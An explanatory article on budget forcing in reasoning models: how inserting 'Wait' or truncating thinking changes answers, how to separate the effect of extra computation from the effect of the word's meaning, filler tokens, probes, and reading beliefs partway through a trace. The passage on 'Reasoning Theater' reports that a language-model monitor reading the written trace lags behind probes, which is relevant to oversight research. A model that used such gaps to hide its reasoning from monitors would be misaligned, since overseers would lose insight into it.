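# How forcing a language model to think longer or stop early changes what it concludes

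## How a model's thinking is made longer or shorter

Budget forcing is a technique for controlling how long a language model reasons before it answers. The software running the model can keep it from finishing its reasoning, usually by inserting one word, most often "Wait". It can also cut the reasoning short, usually by inserting a special token that closes it, so that the model answers at once. Researchers use the technique mainly to measure how accuracy changes with how much computation a model uses on a question.

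### Tokens, traces and the end of thinking

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that writes more before answering also does more computation.

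Some tokens mark structure, such as the end of a user's message, and don't stand for readable text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working-out, called the thinking trace, before its answer. Special tokens separate the trace from the answer. The end-of-thinking token closes the trace and opens the answer, and the model produces it in the same way as any word. At every step the token has some probability, and thinking stops when the software picks it. A trace's natural length is the length it reaches when nobody intervenes. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

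Accuracy tends to rise with thinking because the model can use the trace as scratch paper. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It first writes that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and finally that 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21. Each step uses a remainder from the one before, and once a remainder is written down, the model can read it at every later step. A model that answers immediately has to complete the whole calculation before it writes its first digit. The model can also use the trace to check a result and drop an approach that fails. Some tasks gain little from thinking. OpenAI lists voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification among the common uses for its models with reasoning switched off.

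Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A test-time scaling curve plots accuracy against test-time compute. These curves became famous in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model improved consistently with longer thinking. OpenAI did not publish its method, and many groups tried to reproduce it.

### Budget forcing in both directions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get the same behaviour. They needed a reasoning model and a way to vary how long it thought.

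Muennighoff and colleagues built their model, s1-32B, from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them from mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a thinking trace and a solution for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Training on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 graphics processors. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the right results.

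To vary the thinking they introduced budget forcing, which can set a minimum or a maximum. The minimum works by extension, which means making the model go on thinking after it tried to stop:

1. The model writes its trace until it is about to produce the end-of-thinking token.
2. The software suppresses that token, so the trace stays open.
3. The software may also append a continuation string, which in s1 is normally "Wait".
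4. The model reads the trace with the new word at its end and carries on writing from there.
5. At the next attempt to stop, the software either lets the end-of-thinking token through or repeats the procedure.

The software enforces the maximum thinking length by truncation, which means ending the trace before the model would have ended it. When the number of thinking tokens reaches the limit, the software appends the end-of-thinking token. It may also add the cue "Final Answer:" so that the model gives its current best answer instead of continuing to reason in its visible response. Truncation followed by such a cue is called answer forcing.

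Muennighoff and colleagues define the method by what happens to the end-of-thinking token. Adding "Wait" to lengthen the thinking, or "Final Answer:" to shorten it, is optional. If the software adds either string, the model receives it as part of one continuous text, with no marker separating the words the software inserted from the words the model wrote.

Their example asks how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model counts letter by letter, but it records e as the sixth letter, r as the seventh and y as the eighth, and concludes that the count is 2. The word has nine letters, and the model has skipped one of the two r's before the y. When it tries to stop there, the software suppresses the end-of-thinking token and appends "Wait". The model continues the sentence by proposing to re-read the question carefully, then spells the word out in full and counts three. It answers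 3 and attributes the earlier 2 to reading the word quickly.

### What the forcing gained

The main result is from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. s1-32B solved 15 problems (50.0%) without budget forcing. With budget forcing it solved 17 (56.7%), using about 7,320 thinking tokens on average. The Qwen model had solved 8 (26.7%) before the extra training on 1,000 examples, so that training accounts for most of the improvement and budget forcing for a small part.

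Two problems are weak evidence for the size of an effect. Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison of training sets shows how uncertain such small differences are. A version of the model trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3% on the same exam, one problem more than s1-32B's 50.0%, and their 95% interval for that difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better.

The gains are smaller on the other two tests, which have more questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the score rose from 92.6% to 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, it rose from 56.6% to 59.6%. Part of these gains came from truncation. With a ceiling of around 30,000 thinking tokens and no extension with "Wait", the model already scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, because the ceiling lets a model stuck in an endless loop finish with a guess instead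 of never answering. Extension therefore added nothing on MATH500 and four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond.

When Muennighoff and colleagues prevented the model from stopping two, four and six times on the AIME problems, the gains levelled off at about six. Suppressing the end-of-thinking token too often can make the model repeat itself in loops instead of reasoning further. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how far its thinking can be extended.

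### Four kinds of length control

The s1 procedure combines two operations that a researcher can also use separately. The first is to insert text, which anyone with access to the trace can do at any point in it. The text might be "Wait", "Hmm" or "Next" where the model tried to stop, or a request for the answer after a truncation. The second is to control only the end-of-thinking token. If the software sets that token's probability to zero, the model produces another likely token instead, and the trace grows without any inserted text. The software can also insert the token early to end the trace at a length the researcher chooses.

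A third way is to ask for longer or shorter thinking in the prompt, without altering the trace directly. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this for comparison. They stated a maximum number of tokens, or a maximum number of steps of about 100 tokens each, or simply told the model to think for a short or a long time. Their model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to encourage thinking and "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. Anthropic warns that small changes of wording can matter, and that the discouraging phrase does not reliably reduce thinking on one current model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

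The fourth way is a setting that the provider offers alongside the prompt. For a time, this was often a number of tokens. Anthropic let developers set a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens or more. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the budget was a target rather than a strict cap, and the model could stop well short of it. Google had a similar budget for its Gemini 2.5 models and noted that a model might go over or under it. Both companies have since moved to named levels. Google recommends them from Gemini 3 onward, and Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward reject requests that contain a token budget.

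### What customers of closed models can use

In late 2026 the three main providers of closed models, whose weights are not public, all sell access to thinking on similar terms.

| Provider | Setting | Levels, with an example model | Access to the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effort | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max (Claude Fable 5.2) | A summary at most |
| OpenAI | Reasoning effort | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max (GPT-6 Astra) | Raw text hidden; token count reported |
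| Google | Thinking level | Low, medium, high (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | An optional summary and an encrypted record |

Newer models follow the same pattern. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers on November 10, 2026, and ngrok, a company that passes requests on to model providers, advertises a choice of thinking level for each request in its notice *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026). People who don't write code can also adjust how much a model thinks. Anthropic's Claude app has an effort menu next to the send button. Google began to roll out low, medium and high thinking levels in the Gemini app in October, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

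An effort level influences how much a model thinks but does not fix the amount. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the company's setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the model still decides how much to think about each request. Often thinking cannot be turned off entirely. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 do not allow it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept an effort of "none". The gains from more effort also diminish as the level rises. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain in capability by "high", and that gains above that level are uneven and depend on the task.

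All three providers offer one hard limit, a maximum number of output tokens that covers thinking and answer together. If the model reaches the limit while still thinking, generation stops. Unlike truncation, this limit doesn't add an end-of-thinking token or prompt the model for its best guess, so the customer may pay for the thinking and receive an empty reply. Google's *Gemini thinking* recommends using a lower thinking level to save money without cutting answers off.

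Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot use budget forcing proper. To append "Wait" at the right place or suppress a token, they would need to see the trace as the model writes it and control how the software picks the next token. Anthropic returns the full trace only in encrypted form, with a readable summary written by a different model. Its rules forbid customers to edit the thinking before sending it back during a task that uses tools. Current Claude models also reject prefilling, in which the customer writes the opening words of the model's reply. OpenAI and Google likewise keep the raw text to themselves and pass it between requests in encrypted form. Customers of these companies can therefore only ask for longer or shorter thinking in the prompt or choose a thinking level. Outside researchers who want to intervene in a trace have to work with models whose weights they can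 download.

### A dial made of words

Muennighoff and colleagues present budget forcing as a way to control test-time compute, and they plot accuracy against the number of thinking tokens. The method also changes the text the model works from, because it inserts words into the model's own reasoning when the model has reached a conclusion. It therefore intervenes more directly than the effort setting on Anthropic's closed models, which writes the chosen level into the prompt.

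In the raspberry example, adding "Wait" gave the model room for a second count, but it also introduced a word that people commonly use when they notice a mistake. Either could have turned the 2 into a 3. Muennighoff and colleagues tried other strings and found that "Wait" generally worked best, which suggests that it does more than keep the trace open. Truncation raises the same difficulty, since "Final Answer:" shortens the thinking and also prompts the model to commit to an answer. When an answer changes after either intervention, the change may therefore come from the amount of thinking, the meaning of the inserted words, or both.

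## Separating the meaning of an intervention from the computation it buys

An experiment that only compares stopping the model with adding "Wait" cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the extra thinking, because the two always occur together. A third condition can separate them by having the model think for just as long after a string that gives no hint about whether its answer so far is right.

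### Splitting the total change in two

Take one question and one thinking trace, at the point where the model tries to stop. Let A(s, n) be the probability that the model ends with the right answer if the software appends the string s and the model then writes n more thinking tokens. Let A(stop now) be the probability if the software lets the model stop. The total effect of extending the trace with "Wait" is A("Wait", n) − A(stop now), which is the sum of two parts:

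- The compute effect is A(neutral, n) − A(stop now). It is the change due to having n more tokens to work with.
- The semantic effect is A("Wait", n) − A(neutral, n). It is the change due to the meaning of "Wait", with the number of tokens held fixed.

In an invented example, a model is right 60% of the time if it stops, 62% after a neutral string and 500 more tokens, and 57% after "Wait" and 500 more tokens. The total effect of "Wait" is −3 points, the sum of a compute effect of +2 and a semantic effect of −5. A researcher without the neutral condition would wrongly conclude that longer thinking hurts this model, although it raises accuracy by 2 points when the added string is neutral. If the neutral string gave 55% and "Wait" gave 63%, the same researcher would make the opposite mistake, using a test-time scaling curve to attribute a 3-point gain to computation when it came entirely from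 the word.

A is a probability because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same trace can continue in many ways. Researchers have to estimate A by running many continuations. In the first example, they would need nearly 800 independent continuations in each condition for the 5-point semantic effect to be twice its standard error. One run through the 30 AIME problems from 2024 would provide too few to detect it. The average can also hide changes in individual answers, because helpful flips (wrong to right) may cancel harmful ones (right to wrong).

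The same approach works for truncation. A researcher cuts the trace at a chosen point and closes it either with the end-of-thinking token alone or with the token and the cue "Final Answer:". The change in accuracy from the full-length trace to the trace closed with the token alone estimates the effect of the lost computation. The further change when the cue is added estimates the effect of the cue's meaning. This assumes that the token ends the reasoning, but *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often continue reasoning in the visible answer after a forced stop.

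### Hard cases for the definition

No inserted string is fully neutral. "Next" suggests that the current step is finished, and a line break suggests a new paragraph. Models learn these associations from text. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced models' habit of writing "Wait" mainly to training data that already contained it. A token that isn't a word can also have its own effect. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, trained a new token to extend traces. It often raised accuracy more than "Wait" did under the same budget rule.

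The semantic effect therefore depends on the reference string. If a second neutral string in the invented example gave 59% instead of 62%, the compute effect would be −1 and the semantic effect −2, while the total stayed at −3. Researchers can try several reference strings and report the range.

Blocking a model's attempt to stop can carry meaning even when no text is inserted. In the traces that a reasoning model learns from, the end-of-thinking token normally follows soon after the conclusion, so a trace that continues past "the answer is 2" looks like one in which something still needed attention. If the software suppresses the token and inserts nothing, the next most likely token may itself be a doubt word. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a form of budget forcing that suppressed early attempts to stop. Accuracy stayed about the same for a DeepSeek model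 with 14 billion parameters and could fall for one with 70 billion, which the study attributes to the reasoning drifting when it continued unnecessarily. Such a loss would count towards the compute effect, although the extra computation may not have caused it. The semantic effect doesn't have this problem, because the software blocks the stop in both the "Wait" condition and the neutral one.

The string also changes how long the model continues, which can bias comparisons between continuations of similar length. Suppose most continuations after "Next" end within 200 tokens, whether or not the answer is right, while those after "Wait" end that soon only when a quick check confirms the answer. Comparing only the continuations that end within 200 tokens would then set nearly all the "Next" cases against the easiest "Wait" cases and make "Wait" look better than it is. Rejection sampling, which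 Muennighoff and colleagues describe, has the same problem because it generates traces until one fits a length limit, so its answers are those the model gives when its trace happens to fit. Cutting every continuation at exactly n tokens avoids this selection but adds a truncation to each condition. Letting each continuation run to its own end measures the combined effect of the string and the thinking it sets off, which is the right quantity for deciding whether to use "Wait" but doesn't isolate the semantic effect.

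Equal token counts do not guarantee equal work either. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that all the several open reasoning models it tested on AIME problems fell into endless repetition at low temperatures, where the choice of tokens has little randomness. Models trained on another model's traces looped far more than the model they had learned from. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops of repeated statements were significantly more common in reasoning models than in base models or models trained only to follow instructions. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B on traces from a Gemini model and normally ran it at a temperature of zero, so their experiments combined two conditions that favour loops. If "Wait" causes more traces to loop than a neutral string does, the resulting loss is part of the semantic effect, because the wording caused it. Researchers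 would need to count the loops to see that the model had done less work with the same number of tokens.

### Computation without content

Filler tokens, the extreme case of a neutral string, are dots, counting sequences or other fixed text that a researcher puts before the answer in place of written reasoning. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any of them. The model still computes activations (internal numbers) at each filler token, and it can use them to do intermediate work.

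At first, models seemed to need special training to benefit from filler. *Think before you speak* (2023) introduced a pause token, which it inserted at random places in the training text and used again when the model answered questions. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. It also trained a model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, which involves finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The filler version's advantage grew as the lists got longer, up to length 12, even though the version without filler had trained for five times as many steps.

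Larger models can now use filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and made them answer without written reasoning. With 100 to 500 filler items, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions like this and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on the Mozart-type questions. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the software gave it an empty thinking trace. On questions that required adding two facts, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers, but the net gain was only about 3 points, so filler must also have made many correct answers wrong.

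Two further results suggest that the models computed something at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, and a model processes text from left to right, so it can't work on a question at earlier positions. Brauer and colleagues ran the model on pairs of questions that differed in one fact, and copied its stored internal state at the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. The filler positions therefore held information specific to the question, and the model used it.

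Other experiments show why a gain from filler doesn't measure computation alone. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and 17 types of filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8% but made no clear difference to Qwen3-235B's. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten. The newer Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler. Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to nearly zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Although unrelated to multiplication, these lists clearly changed how the model interpreted the task.

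Baherwani and colleagues also prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. In one setting, multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained, so it can't have come from the filler positions working on the question. For this and other reasons, they do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, found a similar effect when they put a long row of slashes before the question. All six of their models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on the AIME problems of 2024. They attribute the gains to a shift in the models' activations that leaves fewer values close to zero. Producing this shift directly, with a small code change and no added tokens, gave similar gains. By contrast, Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question did nothing, although the two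 groups used different models and tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models with pause tokens between reasoning steps and gained up to 6 points on mathematics. In a synthetic test, models trained with pauses overwrote about a quarter as much of what they had learned earlier as models trained without them, so part of the benefit may arise during training rather than from extra computation when the model answers.

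Research on filler supports the idea that extra computation has an effect of its own, but it doesn't provide a string that measures that effect cleanly. It probably also understates what extra thinking can do, because a model can't use filler to write down intermediate steps. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

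### Three ways to read a belief

Researchers cannot tell from the final answer alone when an intervention takes effect. They also need to know the model's belief partway through its trace. Belief here means the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers at one point in the trace, whatever method researchers use to measure them. On a multiple-choice question, a belief might be 70% for A, 20% for B and 5% each for C and D.

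One way to read a model's belief partway through its reasoning is answer forcing, which interrupts the trace and demands an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) does this after the first B tokens, and repeating it with larger values of B shows how the belief develops. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher reads the probabilities of the option letters. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to numbers by multiplying the probabilities of the digits, each conditional on the digits before it. In an invented example, if a model gives the digits of 204 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, its probability for 204 is 0.36. In the paper's traces, the probability of the correct answer often jumped suddenly instead of rising steadily. However, demanding an answer may prompt a new decision instead of revealing an existing one.

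Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations instead of asking the model for it. But the probe may learn to solve the questions itself, or pick up information in the activations that the model does not use.

The simplest measure is stated confidence, which the researcher gets by asking the model how sure it is. Hwang and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher where words such as "Therefore" were more probable in the trace relative to words such as "Wait", with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 across four models. The correlation of 0.80 was not statistically significant, which implies that it rests on only about half a dozen data points. The correlations also don't establish whether doubt words lower stated confidence or merely accompany low confidence.

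### When the belief and the written trace part

The written trace is supposed to contain the model's reasoning, so reading it might make these methods unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading the trace reveals the model's eventual answer as early as the other methods do. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. A model can answer most MMLU-Redux questions from memory, while GPQA Diamond requires more working out.

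At successive points in each trace, they used three methods to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The first forced DeepSeek-R1 to answer by closing the trace and writing the opening of a formatted reply, so that the next token had to be an option letter. The second was a probe that combined activations from all the positions so far. The third was a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the partial trace and named the answer the text pointed to, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

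The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the model's traces. A simpler probe that used one position at a time reached 32%, and one trained on random labels reached 28%, which is about chance. The near-chance result with random labels is evidence that the probe was decoding information already in the activations rather than computing the answers itself.

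On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero in the table means the monitor improved at about the same rate as the method it is compared with.

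| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% to option B before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. In another example, about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model began to consider how Python 3 differs, and its text and the probe's reading switched to a new answer at about the same time.

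The size of the gap on easy questions depends partly on the monitor's instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, a restriction that did not apply to the probe or the forced answer. The instructions cannot explain the whole pattern, because the monitor had the same ones on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1's gap nearly disappeared.

The probe and the forced answer did not always agree. In two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (14 and 32 billion parameters), forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may depend too much on whatever the model is working through at that moment.

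They also examined backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, where doubt words commonly appear. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. These traces had 0.020 such events per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. In some settings reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading, but in others they came before it or showed no consistent relation to it. A "Wait" that a model writes unprompted is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but an inserted one isn't, because the software adds it however confident the model is.

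### Whether "belief" claims too much

These probabilities may not count as beliefs. A person's belief normally stays the same however you ask about it, fits with their other beliefs and guides their actions. The probabilities here can change with the method of reading them, as the disagreement between forced answers and probes shows. A probe may also detect information that has no influence on the answer. Baherwani and colleagues note that decoding information from a model with their probes does not prove that the model uses it. Even the 90% reading in the "New World Order" example could mean only that the question made B the likely outcome, without the model having settled on anything.

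These are good reasons not to infer conviction or self-doubt from a probability. But to measure the effects of budget forcing, researchers only need to know whether the probabilities of the answers differ between two conditions when read the same way in both. Even if forcing an answer distorts the model's belief, the comparison can still reveal a difference, as long as the distortion is the same in both conditions. For example, researchers can read the probabilities right after "Wait" or a neutral string of the same length, before the model writes anything more. Any difference comes from the strings themselves, because the model has done no extra thinking in either condition.

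## Does the word "Wait" itself cause reconsideration?

Researchers have tested whether the meaning of "Wait" matters by extending a model's thinking with different strings. The meaning could affect the text that follows, the final answer, or both. These need to be measured separately because a model can respond to "Wait" with a page of checking and still keep its answer.

### Different strings at the point of stopping

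Muennighoff and colleagues overrode s1-32B's first two attempts to stop and varied what they appended each time. The table shows how many questions the model then answered correctly.

| Appended at each of two extensions | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | MATH500 (500 questions) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 15 (50.0%) | 465 (93.0%) | 114 (57.6%) |
| Nothing | 15 (50.0%) | 451 (90.2%) | 109 (55.1%) |
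| "Alternatively" | 15 (50.0%) | 461 (92.2%) | 118 (59.6%) |
| "Hmm" | 15 (50.0%) | 465 (93.0%) | 118 (59.6%) |
| "Wait" | 16 (53.3%) | 465 (93.0%) | 118 (59.6%) |

"Wait" led "Hmm" only on AIME, and by one problem. Muennighoff and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison, but the 95% intervals in their comparison of training sets extended about 5 problems either way on AIME, 12 on MATH500 and 15 on GPQA Diamond. The margins are probably narrower here, because the same model wrote the same trace up to its first attempt to stop. Even so, a difference of one AIME problem or four GPQA questions could easily be chance.

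The net loss of 14 problems on MATH500 when nothing was appended is harder to dismiss as chance. Without any extension, the model got 35 problems wrong. A net loss of 14 would be within ordinary chance variation only if the extensions had corrected roughly half of those 35 and spoiled 30 or more right answers. That much turnover is unlikely on a test where the model already scores 93%.

On MATH500, two extensions therefore lowered the score when no string was added, but not when "Wait" was added. If the empty string is the reference, the compute effect is −14 questions and the semantic effect of "Wait" is +14. But the empty string is a poor reference, because preventing the model from stopping can itself disturb the reasoning. "Hmm" avoided the loss equally well, so the benefit isn't specific to "Wait". The continuations could also differ in length between strings, so the table doesn't show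 how much of any difference comes from meaning.

### The same comparison with more samples

Ringel and colleagues' comparison of strings has much less statistical noise, because they sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, 16 to each MATH500 problem and 6 to each of the 1,209 problems in a revised version of GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. They used three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Besides single words, they tried a sentence, "Critique your previous step and try again", and the continue-thinking token they had trained for the purpose. The table gives accuracy after up to three extensions, with a cap of 9,216 tokens.

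| Appended at each extension | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 78.1% | 88.8% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Critique sentence | 76.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| "Hmm" | 79.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Learned token | 83.7% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 90.0% |

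The standard errors are all below 0.7 points, so gaps of 2 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. "Wait" and "Hmm" are within a point of each other in every column, as they were in s1. Both scored about 5 points higher than "Alternatively" on GSM8K with the Llama model under the same limits on extensions and tokens, so the choice of string changed final answers. On the harder AIME problems, the strings made little difference to the two Qwen models, but "Wait" raised the Llama model's score on the 2024 exam from 35.7% to 38.4%.

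The critique sentence is a more explicit request for reconsideration than any of the single words, yet it produced almost no gain and lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score by 2 points. A string's literal meaning is thus a poor guide to its effect. Familiarity may explain this. Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote "wait" between three and six times per thousand tokens on five tests, whereas an abrupt instruction in the middle of a thought is probably rare in its traces.

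Ringel and colleagues trained a token to extend reasoning instead of choosing a word for its meaning. They added the token to each model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait". They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, to make forced continuations end more often in a correct answer in the required format. With two extensions and a cap of 8,192 tokens, the learned token raised the smallest model's GSM8K score by 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 for "Wait".

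After the learned token, the models most often began by checking or reconsidering earlier steps. In one example, the question asks for the weekly income of a farm that produces 252 eggs a day and sells them at $2 a dozen. The model assumed the farm had 27 chickens, each laying 252 eggs, and arrived at $7,938. After the learned token it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct answer, $294. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so training could have turned the token into a cue for something else. The token remained a cue to reconsider, which suggests that reconsideration was useful on these problems, although starting from "Wait" made this outcome more likely.

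The token also produced longer traces, so its advantage does not come purely from its meaning. Ringel and colleagues found that the token still did better when they compared answers of similar length, although sorting finished traces by length can bias the comparison.

Their marking shows that a string can also affect a score by changing the answer's format. When a script accepted only answers in the required box, the smallest model scored 66.4% without an extension and 63.6% after two extensions with "Wait". When another language model marked the answers that the script couldn't read, the scores were 78.4% and 79.7%, so the apparent loss of 2.8 points became a gain of 1.3. The script had shown a loss because "Wait" made the model less likely to box its answer (79% of the time, down from 84%).

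These results come from small models with the same teacher and may not carry over to others. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul for the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines whether budget forcing works across model families, in models without reasoning training, and with keywords other than "Wait". They report that it helps in some cases but not in others.

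### Where models get the word

A model's response to an inserted "Wait" depends on what it learned about the word in training. Kou and colleagues investigated when models pick up the word by counting its occurrences at successive stages of training. This was possible because the developers of some open models, notably OLMo-3, have released copies saved during training.

Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely taught models to write "wait" before they reconsider, despite its reputation for doing so. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied it directly to a base model, one trained only to predict text, that didn't use the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. Of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces, 13 started using it. In OLMo-3,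 its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a late stage of pretraining whose data included such traces.

A model can also become much better at mathematics while it stops writing "wait". Kou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 512 traces whose sentences opened with "Wait," until it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it did not write the word once in three million tokens. In OLMo-3, by contrast, reinforcement learning raised the word's rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens.

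### What a natural "wait" signals

If models write "wait" mostly after mistakes, they may treat an inserted "Wait" as a sign that they have made one. Kou and colleagues tested how strongly the word is associated with errors. For each problem, they prepared a correct partial solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" or another doubt word appeared within two sentences.

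They analysed the results with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals. The hit rate is how often the word appears after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appears when there is none. A function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The measures are:

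- Sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). It is higher when the word separates errors from correct steps more sharply, and zero when the word is equally common after both.
- Criterion, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is lower when the model writes the word more readily, whether or not there is an error.

Before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps. Afterward, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.77 to 1.29, and the bias against writing "wait" (c) fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The word therefore became a better indicator of errors, although it also followed correct steps more often. Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would instead lose its connection with errors.

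An unprompted "wait" is therefore only weak evidence of an error. If one step in 20 contained an error, a thousand steps at the later rates would produce about 37 "waits" after errors and 241 after correct steps, so only about 13% of the "waits" would follow an error. The figures also depend on the model. In two OLMo-3 models that had learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning hardly changed how well doubt words separated errors from correct steps.

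Hwang and colleagues measured how likely a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was to start a new paragraph with "Wait". The average probability was 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. This doesn't mean that the word causes wrong answers, since a model is more likely to write it when it is having trouble with a problem.

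They also compared the position of each "wait" with when the probability of the correct answer jumped. A "rethink" use comes before the jump and typically questions or extends the current line of work. A "recall" use comes after the jump, when the model is double-checking an answer it has already found. They suggest that budget forcing works because enough inserted "Waits" eventually trigger a jump. Their data can't establish this, because every "wait" before the jump counts as a rethink use whether or not it helped cause the jump, and they describe their analyses as correlational.

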